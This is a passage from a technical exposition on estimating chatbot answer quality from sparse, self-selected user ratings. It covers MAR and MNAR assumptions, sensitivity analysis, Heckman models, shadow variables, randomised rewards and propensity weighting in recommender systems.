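An analyst who can't estimate the response ratio κ can still calculate what each value of it would imply. Dividing the equation for u by the equation for d gives

q / (1 − q) = κ × u / d

The left side is the odds that an answer is good. In the log, u / d = 14/30, so the odds are 0.47 times κ. Statisticians call a quantity like κ a sensitivity parameter, and a sensitivity analysis reports the results for a range of its values.

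| Response ratio κ | Estimated share of good answers | 95% interval with 1,000 answers | 95% interval with 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 20–47% | 30–33% |
| 2 | 48% | 33–64% | 47–50% |
| 5 | 70% | 55–82% | 69–71% |
| 10 | 82% | 71–90% | 81–83% |

Beunckens and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Imprecision comes from a limited sample and shrinks from the third column to the fourth. Ignorance comes from the missing answers and appears as the difference between the rows. An analyst who is confident only that κ lies between 2 and 10 has an interval of ignorance from 48% to 82%. Adding imprecision widens the interval to 33–90% with 1,000 answers and 47–83% with 100,000. Beyond 100,000 answers, nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about κ.

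The formula also gives the value of κ at which a decision would change. Suppose a company will keep a new version of its chatbot only if at least half of the answers are good. That is true if κ is at least d / u, or 2.1, so the company needs to know only whether dissatisfied users are at least 2.1 times as likely to respond as satisfied users. This is easier than finding the exact value of κ.

Analysts have to choose a range for κ, and experience with opinion polls could mislead them. Little and Gelman compared seven national polls from the two weeks before the 1988 US presidential election with the results in each state. They estimated that on average supporters of George Bush were about 15% more likely to respond than supporters of Michael Dukakis. Weighting by sex, race, age and education cut the difference to about 6%. An analyst used to such figures might consider a range of 0.67 to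 1.5 generous, but would then conclude that between 24% and 41% of the chatbot's answers are good when the true share is 70%. In user feedback κ can be far from 1, and on eBay it was about 0.05. Analysts can also describe their uncertainty about κ with a probability distribution instead of a range.

### Is a theory of silence more general than MAR?

Nasraoui and Shafto contrast their model of the choice to respond with the usual treatment of missing data in statistics. They show that their model reduces to "missing at random" in one special case, and call it "in fact more general" because it proposes a theory of why data are missing.

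In the special case, the probability of a response does not depend on x, y* or h*, so it is a constant p(a), which in Rubin's terms is MCAR. This leaves out MAR cases that ordinary reweighting handles, such as the two topics with different response rates. The comparison therefore makes standard statistics look more restrictive than it is.

Their framework is more general than MAR because it lets the response depend on y*, but so do MNAR models, which statisticians have fitted for decades. In Rubin's notation, the response model can be any function of the observed and unobserved values. Luce's rule with unrestricted utilities can produce any response rate strictly between 0% and 100%, so the two frameworks cover the same response models apart from those extremes. The *SURF* model of busy users, where nobody ever corrects a right label, needs a rate of 0%, which Luce's rule can't produce.

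Nasraoui and Shafto also let the response depend on h*, the rule that best predicts the user's labels. Molenberghs and colleagues describe an equivalent in statistics, the shared-parameter model, in which an unobserved trait of each person influences both the outcomes and which outcomes are missing. For example, a fussy user may dislike more answers and also complain more readily. Responses would then be MNAR across users even if each user's decision to respond did not depend on the quality of the particular answer.

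As early as 1976, Rubin advised statisticians to "explicitly consider the process that causes missing data far more often", in a passage that Mohan and Pearl quote. He added that they would need models of that process, which the literature had largely neglected. A theory of users' choices is one such model. It becomes useful when it rules out some response models, because a framework that allows every response model fits every log and predicts nothing.

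### What a theory rules out and predicts

Even a rough theory can narrow the range for q. If users have the same incentives as Google's developers, who may get better code by complaining, then κ is above 1 and between 32% and 97% of the answers in the running example are good. If they have the same incentives as eBay's traders, then κ is below 1 and the range is 1.4% to 32%. The two ranges overlap only at 32%, so the choice of theory matters more than any amount of extra data.

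A theory also makes predictions about conditions that the log doesn't cover. The theorem of Molenberghs and colleagues concerns only the data as the system collected them, and two models that fit those data equally well may predict different results after a change to the system. MAR alone makes no such predictions, because it describes the response pattern in one log and not the causes of that pattern. It does make them if the analyst adds a theory, for example that users follow Luce's rule and that quality has no effect on the utility of responding.

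Suppose the company makes rating so much easier that the utility of responding rises tenfold for everyone. If quality has no effect on that utility, the response rate rises from 4.4% to 32% and the share of positive ratings stays at 32%. If the true response rates are 2% and 10%, the overall response rate rises to 28% and the share of positive ratings rises to 43%. With about 300 ratings, chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. The company can therefore use the interface change to distinguish these explanations, which it could not do with the old log.

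An unchanged share of positive ratings is weak evidence for MAR if the improvement was small. If the utility of responding rose by only half, the share would go from 31.8% to 32.7% under the true rates, and the company would need more than 10,000 ratings to distinguish that from no change. The 43% figure also depends on effort entering Luce's rule as a multiplier and on users being alike. The prediction that the share won't change is more robust, since it holds for any change in effort that doesn't alter people's opinions, as long as users who rated more readily were not also easier or harder to please.

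Airbnb's coupon was a test of this kind. The extra reviews it brought in had lower ratings, which is evidence against the idea that quality has no effect on whether users respond.

### Why classification needs a causal model

Mohan and Pearl argue that the reasons for missingness are "a causal, not a statistical concept", and that an analyst needs a model of those reasons before deciding whether data are MAR at all. They draw such models as graphs, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. An arrow from y* to the response means self-censoring. The analyst can then use the graph to identify the class of missingness and, in many cases, which quantities can be recovered from the data.

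Their argument rests on pairs of models that fit any data equally well but require different calculations. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers. Of these, 450 prompted a follow-up question and together received 15 positive and 22 negative ratings. The other 550 received 21 positive and 2 negative ratings.

In one explanation, users who ask a follow-up question keep the conversation open longer and are more likely to notice the rating buttons. Bad answers prompt more follow-ups, but quality has no other effect on who rates. The labels are then MAR given whether the user asked a follow-up, so the analyst should reweight by that variable. The estimated share of good answers is then 0.45 × 15/37 + 0.55 × 21/23, or 68%.

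In the other explanation, some users have more spare time, which makes them more likely both to ask follow-up questions and to rate. Bad answers still prompt more follow-ups, but spare time is unrelated to answer quality. The raters are then a fair sample of all users, and the raw share of positive ratings, 36 out of 60 or 60%, is correct.

Reweighting is wrong in the second case because both a bad answer and spare time can lead a user to ask a follow-up question. Among users who asked one, those with little spare time mostly did so because the answer was bad. Those with more spare time often asked about good answers too, and they supply most of the ratings. So raters are happier than non-raters among users who asked follow-ups, and also among users who didn't. The labels are MCAR, but they become MNAR if the analyst adjusts for follow-ups. Analysts are commonly advised to include as many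 observed variables as possible to make MAR more plausible, but doing that here would introduce the bias.

Mohan and Pearl conclude that no procedure can determine from data alone whether a quantity is recoverable or how to recover it. They also doubt that the labels MCAR, MAR and MNAR are much use, because an analyst needs a causal model to assign them and can use that model to answer the practical questions directly. They seem right that the model has to come first, but it may still be wrong. In particular, an analyst can't use a log of single ratings to test the arrow that matters most for user feedback, the one from y* to the response.

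### When a theory does worse than MAR

Statisticians who prefer MAR can reply that a wrong theory of silence may do more harm than no theory. Their best example is Slovenia's independence vote, in which 88.5% of the electorate turned out and chose independence. Rubin, Stern and Vehovar had estimated 89.2% from the survey by assuming MAR, and 88.3% when they also used a question about secession. They had also tried a model in which people's reluctance to answer a question depended on what their answer would have been, which is a natural theory for a sensitive political question, but it gave 78.2%. Discarding incomplete answers gave 92.8%.

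Molenberghs and colleagues take the result as support for using MAR in the main analysis. Beunckens and colleagues found a further weakness in the most pessimistic theories. Only 16 people said no to both questions, and removing one of them substantially changed the parameters of the two perfectly fitting models with the lowest estimates. Under these theories, the inferred answers of several hundred people depended on the responses of a few dozen others.

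MAR's close estimate in one vote doesn't establish that it is generally reliable, and Beunckens and colleagues caution against drawing that conclusion. The possible error was also smaller in Slovenia, where three-quarters of the people surveyed had answered both questions. Even the worst assumption about the rest could miss by only about 19 points. In the running example, MAR misses by 38 points, and the worst assumptions would miss by more. For user feedback, eBay, Airbnb and LaunchCast also provide direct evidence against MAR.

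Economists who study what data can reveal without strong assumptions reject both MAR and a single MNAR model as defaults. Manski calls MAR an untestable assumption that analysts usually make with little comment on its credibility, and he recommends reporting ranges instead. Molenberghs, Kenward and Goetghebeur (2001), in *Sensitivity analysis for incomplete contingency tables*, criticize MNAR models on similar grounds. An analyst who chooses one model whose parameters the data can identify excludes other possible explanations, so sampling error seems to be the only uncertainty left.

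In *Econometrics for credible policy choice under uncertainty*, Manski restates a "Law of Decreasing Credibility" that describes this trade-off. It holds that stronger assumptions give more powerful conclusions that people have less reason to believe. In the running example, with no assumptions, the share of good answers could be anywhere from 1.4% to 97%. Assuming that dissatisfied users are more likely to respond raises the lower limit to 32%, and assuming they are 2 to 10 times as likely to respond gives a range of 48% to 82%. Assuming an exact value of κ gives a single figure. MAR sets κ to exactly 1 within each topic, which is as strong an assumption as a theory that sets it to exactly 5.

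## Assumptions and designs that recover the missing outcomes

An analyst could calculate the share of good answers from a log of ratings if they knew how often satisfied users respond. In the running example, 1.4% of all answers get a positive rating, so if satisfied users respond 2% of the time, 1.4% / 2% = 70% of the answers must be good. Nabi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022) state the general rule in *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models*. The data identify the distribution of the outcomes if and only if they identify the probability of a response given the outcome. A log of single ratings does not identify that probability, so the analyst has to add an assumption, find another variable or change who responds.

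### Heckman's two equations

The economist James Heckman proposed the best-known method in a 1979 article. The working paper, *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1977), studies 1,735 married women, of whom 812 had a paid job in 1966. Nobody observes what the others would have earned, and whether a woman takes a job depends partly on the wage she could get.

The method uses one equation for the outcome and one for whether the analyst sees it. For feedback, let y* be a user's satisfaction on a continuous scale instead of a yes or no:

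y* = x·β + ε

a = 1 if w·γ + v > 0, and 0 otherwise

Here x lists the observed features that affect satisfaction and w lists those that affect the decision to respond, while β and γ are the weights on them. The errors ε and v stand for everything unobserved. Heckman assumes that they follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ. If ρ is negative, users who are less satisfied than their features predict are also more likely to respond than their features predict, so the labels are MNAR. The average satisfaction of those who respond, as the lecture notes *The Heckman Sample Selection Model* derive it, is

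E(y* | a = 1) = x·β + ρσλ, where λ = φ(w·γ) / Φ(w·γ)

In this formula σ is the standard deviation of ε, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point, which equals the probability of a response. The inverse Mills ratio λ is close to 0 when nearly everyone responds and grows as responses become rarer.

Heckman treated the missing data as a missing-variable problem. A regression on the ratings alone is biased because it leaves out λ, which the analyst can calculate. The analyst first fits a model of who responds, using both raters and silent users, and uses it to calculate λ for every user. They then regress the ratings on x and λ together. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and x·β predicts satisfaction for everyone, including silent users. In Heckman's data, the correction mattered for the number of hours women worked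 but hardly at all for their wages.

The method needs an exclusion restriction, meaning at least one variable in w that affects whether people respond but has no effect on the outcome. Without one, λ depends only on the features already in the outcome equation, and the regression can separate its effect from theirs only because λ is nonlinear in those features while x·β is linear. At response rates of a few percent, λ is almost linear too, so the regression can barely separate the effects.

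*Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), a survey of researchers, created such a variable by randomising rewards and reminders. The response rate was 1.9% with neither and about 4.5% with both rewards and two reminders. Suppose a company did the same with its users and got the same response rates, their satisfaction averaged 3.5 stars with a standard deviation of 1, and ρ was −0.5. Then λ would be 2.44 in the group with the low response rate and 2.11 in the other, and respondents' average ratings would be 2.28 and 2.45 stars. A line through these two points, extended to λ = 0, where everyone responds, would give the true average of 3.5.

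That extension covers more than six times the distance between the two points, so it magnifies any error in them. With 10,000 users in each group, the standard error of the final estimate is about half a star. The shape of the line matters even more. If the analyst instead assumes that satisfaction changes in a straight line with a user's rank, from the most willing to respond to the least, the same two averages imply that the typical user would give 8.6 stars out of 5. The sensible answer depends entirely on the bell-curve assumption, because the data contain nothing about the 95% of users who never respond.

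### What a causal graph can recover

Mohan and Pearl's graphs require weaker assumptions, because an arrow from one variable to another doesn't specify the shape of the effect. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* defines a quantity as recoverable if some procedure estimates it correctly, given enough data, for every distribution that fits the graph and gives each combination of values some chance of being fully recorded.

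Self-censoring variables, such as thumbs ratings, are not recoverable from the graph alone. Obesity in a school survey is also self-censoring if obese students are too embarrassed to reveal their weight.

Data can be MNAR and still be recoverable. Suppose users of the earlier chatbot, which asks about accuracy and helpfulness, rate accuracy 40% of the time if the answer was unhelpful and 10% if it was helpful. They rate helpfulness 50% of the time if the answer was inaccurate and 20% if it was accurate. The data are MNAR because whether each rating is missing depends on the other, which may itself be missing. They are still recoverable because neither rating affects its own missingness and, apart from these effects, users decide separately whether to answer each question.

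| Type of answer | True number | Users who rate both questions | Chance of rating both | Recovered number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and helpful | 5,000 | 100 | 10% × 20% | 5,000 |
| Accurate but unhelpful | 1,000 | 80 | 40% × 20% | 1,000 |
| Inaccurate but helpful | 2,000 | 100 | 10% × 50% | 2,000 |
| Inaccurate and unhelpful | 2,000 | 400 | 40% × 50% | 2,000 |

Only 26% of the 680 users who answer both questions call the answer accurate, while the true share is 60%. The analyst can still estimate the chances in the fourth column from the log. Among users who rated an answer unhelpful, 40% also rated its accuracy. Because accuracy doesn't affect whether users rate accuracy, the same 40% applies to everyone who found the answer unhelpful. Dividing the third column by the fourth gives the correct counts, which add up to the 10,000 answers the chatbot gave. A different total would have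 shown an error in the graph, but a matching total doesn't prove that the graph is correct.

This graph is unlikely to describe real users. Someone who spots an error will probably rate accuracy because of the error, which makes that rating self-censoring. Also, some people rate everything, which links the two decisions.

### Shadow variables

Mohan and Pearl also describe a way to estimate how common an outcome is when the outcome itself affects whether it is reported. In their example, people with high and low incomes differ in how likely they are to report their income, and an employer knows whether each person has enough work experience. Experience is related to income but has no effect on who answers beyond that of income. The analyst can then calculate the share of people with high incomes, provided experience differs between the income groups.

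Statisticians call a variable like experience a shadow variable. It must be related to the outcome but unrelated to the response once the outcome is known. This is the reverse of Heckman's exclusion restriction, which requires a variable that affects the response but not the outcome.

For the running example, suppose a language model reads every transcript and marks the user's problem as resolved or unresolved. Take 100,000 answers, so that the log holds 1,400 positive and 3,000 negative ratings. The model marked 80% of the positively rated answers and 30% of the negatively rated ones as resolved. If the mark is a shadow variable, the same percentages apply to the unrated answers. Over the whole log the model marked 65% as resolved, so

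0.65 = 0.8q + 0.3(1 − q)

and q = 70%. The model can be biased or often wrong, since the ratings reveal how often it is wrong. An analyst who reweighted the ratings by the mark, as if the labels were MAR given the mark, would get 40%.

If the model marked 30% of both groups as resolved, the equation could not determine q and the method would fail. If the two rates were close, the errors would be large. Even with the strong relation here, the standard error is about 16 percentage points for a log of 1,000 answers, because the log has only 14 positive ratings from which to estimate how often the model marks good answers as resolved. It falls to 1.6 points with 100,000 answers.

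A more serious danger is that the mark is related to who responds. Dissatisfied users who complain in the chat may also be the ones who press thumbs-down. If the model treats a complaint as a sign of an unresolved problem, it might mark only 10% of the negatively rated answers as resolved, but 30% of all bad answers. The equation then gives 79%, and no one could detect the mistake from the log.

### AI-generated scores as weak shadow variables

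A yes-or-no mark can identify a yes-or-no outcome, but not the distribution of a five-star rating, which has too many unknown response rates. In *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) propose using language-model scores to estimate a range instead of a single number. They call the score a weak shadow variable because it doesn't have to distinguish every rating from every other, though it must still be unrelated to whether the user responds once the rating and other observed features are known.

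Suppose 20% of answers are truly bad (rated 1), 30% adequate (2) and 50% excellent (3), so the average is 2.3. Users respond to 10% of bad, 1% of adequate and 4% of excellent answers. From these responses alone, the average could be anywhere from 1.04 to 2.96. Now suppose a model marks 20% of bad, 60% of adequate and 80% of excellent answers as resolved, or 62% overall. The mixtures that fit both this figure and the observed ratings range from 2% bad, 84% adequate and 14% excellent to 30% bad, almost none adequate and 70% excellent. This puts the average between 2.12 and 2.40.

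For any number of ratings and scores, the method finds the extremes by linear programming, a standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value of a sum under linear constraints. Let α(f, y) be the share of all users whose answer got score f and who gave rating y, and β(f) the share whose answer got score f and who stayed silent. Both come from the log. The unknown w(y) is the odds of silence for users with opinion y, meaning the number of silent users for each one who responds. For every score f,

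α(f, 1) w(1) + α(f, 2) w(2) + … = β(f), with every w(y) at least 0

The program finds the values of w that minimise the average rating, then those that maximise it. In a real sample, chance variation can make the constraints contradict each other, so the method penalises violations instead of forbidding them, and it limits how large w may be. Chen and colleagues also calculate confidence intervals from repeated smaller subsamples instead of the usual bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the sample. In a simulation, the bootstrap's upper bounds were correct 82% of the time instead of the intended 90%, while the subsampling intervals came close to 90%.

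The researchers tested the method on 3,300 customer-service chats from the Chinese retailer JD.com, which human annotators had rated from 1 to 5. Every rating was known, so they simulated who would respond by asking language models to play customers with various personalities and state how likely they were to leave a rating. Using scores narrowed the range for the average rating by about 89%, from 2.05 points wide to 0.23. The midpoint of the range was off from the true average by a mean of 0.06 points, an error about 41% lower than that of classical MNAR methods.

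The best scores came from prompts that asked for a neutral auditor's view or a simple yes or no on whether the problem was solved. Prompts that asked the model to imitate the particular customer tended to produce scores that predicted the rating better but were also more closely related to who responded. Among customers with the same opinion, the likelihood of responding varied with the score by less than 0.045 for every prompt. The paper's sensitivity analysis for such violations lets the analyst choose how much the odds of silence may vary with the score, and the range widens accordingly.

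The test does not show whether real customers satisfy the assumption, because language models decided who responded. Its response rate was also high. Without scores, the width of the range on a five-point scale is four times the silent share, so a width of 2.05 means about half the customers responded. At the rates in the running example, w is 49 for satisfied users and 9 for dissatisfied ones, and small errors in α are multiplied by the same factors. The midpoint of the range can also be a poor estimate. In one of the paper's simulations, the range was 3.89 to 4.13, but the true average was 3.90.

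### Asking the silent users

The most direct way to learn what silent users think is to pick some of them at random and press them for an answer. In the running example, 956 of 1,000 users stay silent. If a company phones 100 of them and 72 say that the answer was good, the estimated share of good answers is (14 + 0.72 × 956) / 1,000, or 70%, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Dividing the number of good ratings by the estimated number of good answers gives a response rate of 2%, and the same calculation for bad answers gives 10%.

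The standard error would still be about 4 points if the company had 100,000 answers and phoned 100 silent users. Volunteers are only 4.4% of users, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the phone calls.

*An integrated approach to test for missing not at random* (Noonan, Adediran and colleagues, 2022) uses follow-up answers to test for MNAR, which the original data do not allow. The analyst combines the original respondents with the people who answered later, and fits a logistic regression that predicts who was originally silent from the outcome and the observed features. MAR implies that the coefficient on the outcome is zero. The combined sample contains far too few silent people, but in a logistic regression this changes only the constant term. With 14 positive and 30 negative ratings and the 100 phone calls, a dissatisfied user's estimated odds of responding are about 5.5 times a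 satisfied user's, close to the true 5.4, and the test easily rejects MAR.

A random follow-up can be spread too thinly to detect weaker effects. Noonan and colleagues therefore choose the range of observed features where a follow-up would be most informative, and sample at random within it. For example, a company could phone users about a few topics instead of all of them.

The follow-up works only if most of the people contacted answer. If 40 of the 100 pick up the phone and 30 of those are satisfied, the satisfied share of the sample could be anywhere from 30% to 90%. The overall share of good answers is then between 30% and 87%. Users may also have forgotten what they thought of an answer by the time someone calls.

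Companies can avoid the problem by choosing which answers to label and paying annotators to label them. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) considers a researcher with a fixed budget and a large set of items that two AI models have already labelled. For each item, the researcher can buy a true label, buy a cheaper judgement of which AI label is better, or buy nothing. The researcher chooses among these options at random, with probabilities that depend only on what is already known about the item, such as its text and the AI labels. The missing labels are therefore MAR by design. Because the researcher knows the probabilities exactly, inverse propensity weighting works without a theory of how people behave.

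This guarantee applies to items, and only if annotators label everything they receive. If they can skip difficult items, whether a label is missing can again depend on the outcome. A paid annotator also can't report the opinion of the user who asked the question.

### Randomised rewards

A company can also raise the reward for responding for a random group of users. This group and the other users have the same opinions on average, so any difference between their ratings comes from who responds, provided the reward doesn't change what people say.

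Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021), in *Selection in Surveys*, could check this approach against government records of employment and earnings, which covered both participants and non-participants. Statistics Norway invited a random sample of 10,000 adults to a survey about the spring 2020 lockdown. Among those invited online, randomly chosen groups had a 0 to 10% chance of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. Participation was 45.7% without a reward and 51.6% with the highest rewards.

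The reward changed the mix of people who took part. Among participants without a reward, 7.5% said they had applied for unemployment benefits, compared with 10.4% of those with a high reward. Subtracting one group's results from the other's, as in Airbnb's coupon experiment, isolates the people who took part because of the reward. An estimated 32% of them had lost their job or been furloughed, compared with 3.4% of people who would have taken part anyway. The two types did not differ detectably in age, sex, education or immigrant status, so reweighting by these characteristics could not remove the difference and often made the estimates worse.

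Knowing that selection existed was not enough for the researchers to work out how to correct it. According to the records, 57% of adults had a job before the lockdown.

| Method | Estimated share with a job before the lockdown |
|---|---|
| Average of participants | 65% |
| Worst-case range, no assumptions | 30–83% |
| Worst-case range using the randomised rewards | 34–83% |
| Straight line in willingness to take part | 77% |
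| Heckman's model | 83% |
| Government records | 57% |

Heckman's model did worse than no correction. Nearly everyone who took part because of the reward had a job, so the model predicted that people who still did not take part were even more likely to have one. Dutz and colleagues think there were two types of non-participant. Some saw the invitation and declined, perhaps because they were busy at work. Others never saw it, and these probably had weaker ties to the labour market. A larger reward recruits only people of the first type, so extrapolating from them misrepresents the second.

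Reminders supported this explanation. People who took part only after a reminder in the survey's second week had lower earnings and were less likely to have a job than earlier participants. The researchers then built a model in which people differ in when they notice the invitation and how large a reward they need, which gave narrower ranges that were closer to the records. *A Survey Selection Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) uses timing alone, extrapolating from the difference between early and late respondents to people who never respond. In Norway, this would at least have moved the estimate in the right direction, unlike the rewards.

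Chatbot users who never notice the rating buttons are like the Norwegians who never saw the invitation. Offering a reward for ratings can't influence them unless the company also makes the buttons easier to notice.

### Two reward levels in the running example

Two randomised groups, one offered a reward and one not, can be enough to identify the share of good answers, q, given an assumption about how the reward changes behaviour. One such assumption is that the reward multiplies every user's odds of responding by the same factor m, which follows from Luce's rule if the reward multiplies the utility of responding. The four unknowns are then q, m and the two response rates without a reward. Each group supplies a rate of positive ratings and a rate of negative ones, which gives four equations.

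If m = 10, the rates of positive and negative ratings in the running example rise from 1.4% and 3.0% to 11.9% and 15.8%. To check a candidate value of q, let u be the rate of positive ratings in one of the groups. A share q − u of the users in that group are satisfied and silent, so the odds that a satisfied user responds are u / (q − u). Dividing the odds in the rewarded group (subscript 2) by those in the other (subscript 1) gives the factor for satisfied users:

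m = [u₂ / (q − u₂)] / [u₁ / (q − u₁)]

The factor for dissatisfied users follows in the same way from the rates of negative ratings, with 1 − q in place of q. The candidate is right only if the two factors are equal.

| Candidate share of good answers | True factor 10: satisfied | True factor 10: dissatisfied | True factor 2: satisfied | True factor 2: dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 13.4 | 6.5 | 2.06 | 1.89 |
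| 50% | 10.8 | 7.2 | 2.02 | 1.92 |
| 70% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 9.8 | 21.3 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

As the candidate value rises, the factor for satisfied users falls and the factor for dissatisfied users rises, so the two are equal only at 70%. With 10,000 users in each group, the standard error of the estimate is about 3.5 percentage points if the true factor is 10. If the true factor is 2, the standard error is about 34 points, which makes the estimate useless, and reducing it to 3.5 would take almost a million users in each group.

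The difference comes from how rare responses are. When u is tiny compared with q, the formula reduces to roughly u₂ / u₁ whatever q is. The candidates become distinguishable only when a group of users starts to run out of nonrespondents. Rewards large enough to cause that are hard to find. In the survey of researchers, rewards and reminders together multiplied the overall odds of responding by about 2.4. Airbnb's coupon multiplied them by 1.8, and the highest rewards in Norway by 1.3.

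The estimate is also very sensitive to the assumption of a common factor. Suppose the reward doubles the odds of responding for satisfied users but multiplies them by 2.1 for dissatisfied users, perhaps because they feel the company owes them something. Even with unlimited data, the method then gives an estimate of 53% good answers when the true share is 70%. If the factor for dissatisfied users is 1.9, the estimate is 79%.

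Differences between individual users can cause larger errors. In the earlier version with habitual raters, a reward that multiplies these raters' odds of rating by 10 and leaves the other 88% of users silent produces positive ratings from 5.6% of users and negative ratings from 3.5%. An analyst who assumes that all users are alike would conclude that about 96% of the answers are good. The analyst cannot detect this error from the log, because four equations in four unknowns leave no extra equation to test the assumption.

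A third group with a different reward would add two equations and only one unknown, its own factor, so the data could contradict the assumption. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) had enough groups for this. It surveyed professors, randomly offering them nothing, a lottery for a gift card, a vote on which charities would receive a donation, or both rewards, and used the variation for a Heckman correction. The rewards would have to differ more in size than in kind, because a charity vote may attract different people from a gift card. This check is still weak when few people respond, because positive and negative ratings then rise almost in proportion in every group, whatever the share of good answers. Identifying q depends almost entirely on the assumption of a common factor, which the data can do little to confirm.

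## Correcting recommender systems trained on volunteered ratings

A recommender system has to predict what each user would think of each item they have not rated, not just the overall share of satisfied users. It usually learns only from volunteered ratings. Researchers have corrected for users choosing what to rate with joint models, which fit the ratings and the decisions to rate together, and with weighting methods, which give a rating more weight the less likely the system was to receive it. Both methods need information that volunteered ratings do not contain.

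### Tests that hide the bias

Developers usually test a recommender by holding back some of the ratings and predicting them. Marlin and colleagues described in 2011 how this can be badly misleading. Suppose users rate only the items they would give five stars. The system learns to predict five stars for everything, and the test shows no error because the held-back ratings are all five stars. If users would give every other item one star, the system's predictions for those items are as wrong as possible.

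*Unsupervised Learning with Non-Ignorable Missing Data* (Marlin, Roweis and Zemel, 2005) had already shown a milder version of this in a simulation. It generated 5,000 users' ratings of 100 items and hid half of them, low ratings more often than high ones. Of the fitted models, the one that assumed the ratings were missing at random (MAR) had the lowest error on the visible ratings and the highest error on the full set. To test such models on real people, the paper proposed letting users rate whatever they liked and then asking them to rate items picked at random. The LaunchCast study did this a year later, and researchers have used its random song ratings as a test set ever since.

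### Fitting ratings and responses together

The simplest joint model, CPT-v, gives each star value v its own probability of reaching the log:

P(a = 1 | y* = v) = μᵥ

The name refers to the conditional probability table that holds the five values of μ. CPT-v also needs a model of the ratings themselves. Marlin and colleagues used one that sorts users into groups with similar tastes, so that a member of group k would give item d a rating of v with probability β(v, d, k). The probability of a recorded rating of v is then μᵥ × β(v, d, k). A missing rating could have had any value, so its probability is a sum:

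(1 − μ₁) β(1, d, k) + (1 − μ₂) β(2, d, k) + … + (1 − μ₅) β(5, d, k)

The algorithm starts from a guess at β and μ. It estimates which group each user probably belongs to and what the missing ratings probably were, uses those estimates to update β and μ, and repeats until the fit stops improving. If the five values of μ are equal, the model reduces to MAR.

In the 2007 LaunchCast study, Marlin and colleagues estimated μ, the probability that a listener volunteers a rating given its star value, from 400 listeners who had each rated ten random songs. For each star value, they took these listeners' volunteered ratings of that value as a share of all listener-song pairs, and divided it by the value's share of the random ratings. The estimates for one to five stars were 1.4%, 1.1%, 2.7%, 6.3% and 22.5%. At these rates, if a listener's true opinions were spread evenly over the five values, about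 two-thirds of the ratings they volunteered would be five stars.

The researchers then trained the model on about 218,000 volunteered ratings and tested it on 50,000 random ones from other listeners. With μ fixed at these estimates, the predictions were off by 0.71 stars on average, compared with 1.21 stars for the same taste model under MAR.

Much of this gain depended on the 4,000 random ratings used to estimate μ. When the algorithm learned μ along with the tastes, using the estimates only as a prior, it still beat MAR but did not come close to 0.71. It tended to infer that almost all the missing ratings were two stars. Similarly, in some of the 2005 simulations, CPT-v estimated that nearly every rating above one star reaches the log, which implies that almost every missing rating is one star. This resembles the explanation in the running example that every satisfied user responds, which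 no log of ratings can rule out.

Marlin and Zemel (2009), in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, added a model called Logit-vd, in which the chance of a rating also depends on the item:

P(a = 1 | y* = v, item d) = 1 / (1 + e^−(σᵥ + ω_d))

This is the same S-shaped formula as Luce's rule for a yes-or-no choice. The score σᵥ depends on the user's opinion, while ω_d is higher for items that attract many ratings from everyone, such as heavily promoted songs. On random songs, CPT-v and Logit-vd predicted ratings and ranked songs better than the models that assumed MAR, and Logit-vd predicted ratings slightly better than CPT-v. Here the algorithm learned the response probabilities from volunteered ratings and used random ratings only to choose the number of groups, so the assumptions about groups and response probabilities evidently supplied some of the missing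 information.

On songs listeners had chosen to rate, however, the taste model that assumed MAR predicted ratings significantly better than either. Marlin and Zemel consider the random songs the more relevant test, because a recommender has to judge songs the user has not yet rated. But most random songs received low ratings, so a ranking test on them may largely measure how well a model distinguishes bad songs from slightly better ones.

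*Probabilistic Matrix Factorization with Non-random Missing Data* (Hernandez-Lobato, Houlsby and Ghahramani, 2014) replaces the groups with matrix factorisation, which describes each user and item by a list of numbers. It models both the ratings and the responses this way, and reports better predictions than the MAR version of the method and than Marlin and Zemel's approach.

### Why weighting works and when it doesn't

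Weighting methods keep the usual taste model and change how much each rating counts. The propensity p is the probability that an output receives a rating. Let δ be whatever the analyst wants to add up over all outputs. It could be 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one, or the squared error of a predicted rating. The analyst adds up δ / p over the rated outputs only. An output therefore contributes δ / p with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected contribution is

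p × (δ / p) + (1 − p) × 0 = δ

The weighted total is therefore right on average, as long as no propensity is zero. The derivation holds whatever people's reasons for responding, so p may depend on the latent outcome y*. So in the running example, weighting the 14 positive ratings by 50 and the 30 negative ones by 10 recovers the 700 good answers and 300 bad ones.

Now suppose the company has to estimate the propensities and uses features unrelated to quality, such as the time of day. Users respond to 44 of 1,000 answers, so the estimated propensities average 4.4% and each rating counts about 23 times. The weighted counts are 318 good answers and 682 bad ones, so the estimated share of good answers is 32%, the same as without weights. Adding the topic as a feature raises it only to 34%, as before.

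A propensity model that uses only observed features gives the same weight to a satisfied user and a dissatisfied user with the same features. It therefore assumes that ratings are missing at random (MAR) given those features, even if its designers describe the ratings as missing not at random (MNAR).

Weighting also makes estimates noisier. In the running example, the number of positive ratings typically varies by about 3.7 by chance, and each counts for 50 answers, so the standard error of the estimated share is about 19 percentage points. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by 1,000 introduces a small bias but reduces the standard error to about 7 points. Another common remedy, clipping, sets a minimum propensity. With a minimum of 4%, each positive rating counts 25 times, the weighted counts are 350 positive and 300 negative, and the estimate falls to 54%.

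### Where the propensities come from

In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) applied weighting from survey research and causal inference to rating prediction. They first showed by simulation that weighting can change which recommender looks best. They took film ratings from 944 users, filled in the missing ones with a model, and hid 95% of the completed set. Ratings of four or five stars were the most likely to stay visible, and each star below four reduced that chance by a factor of four.

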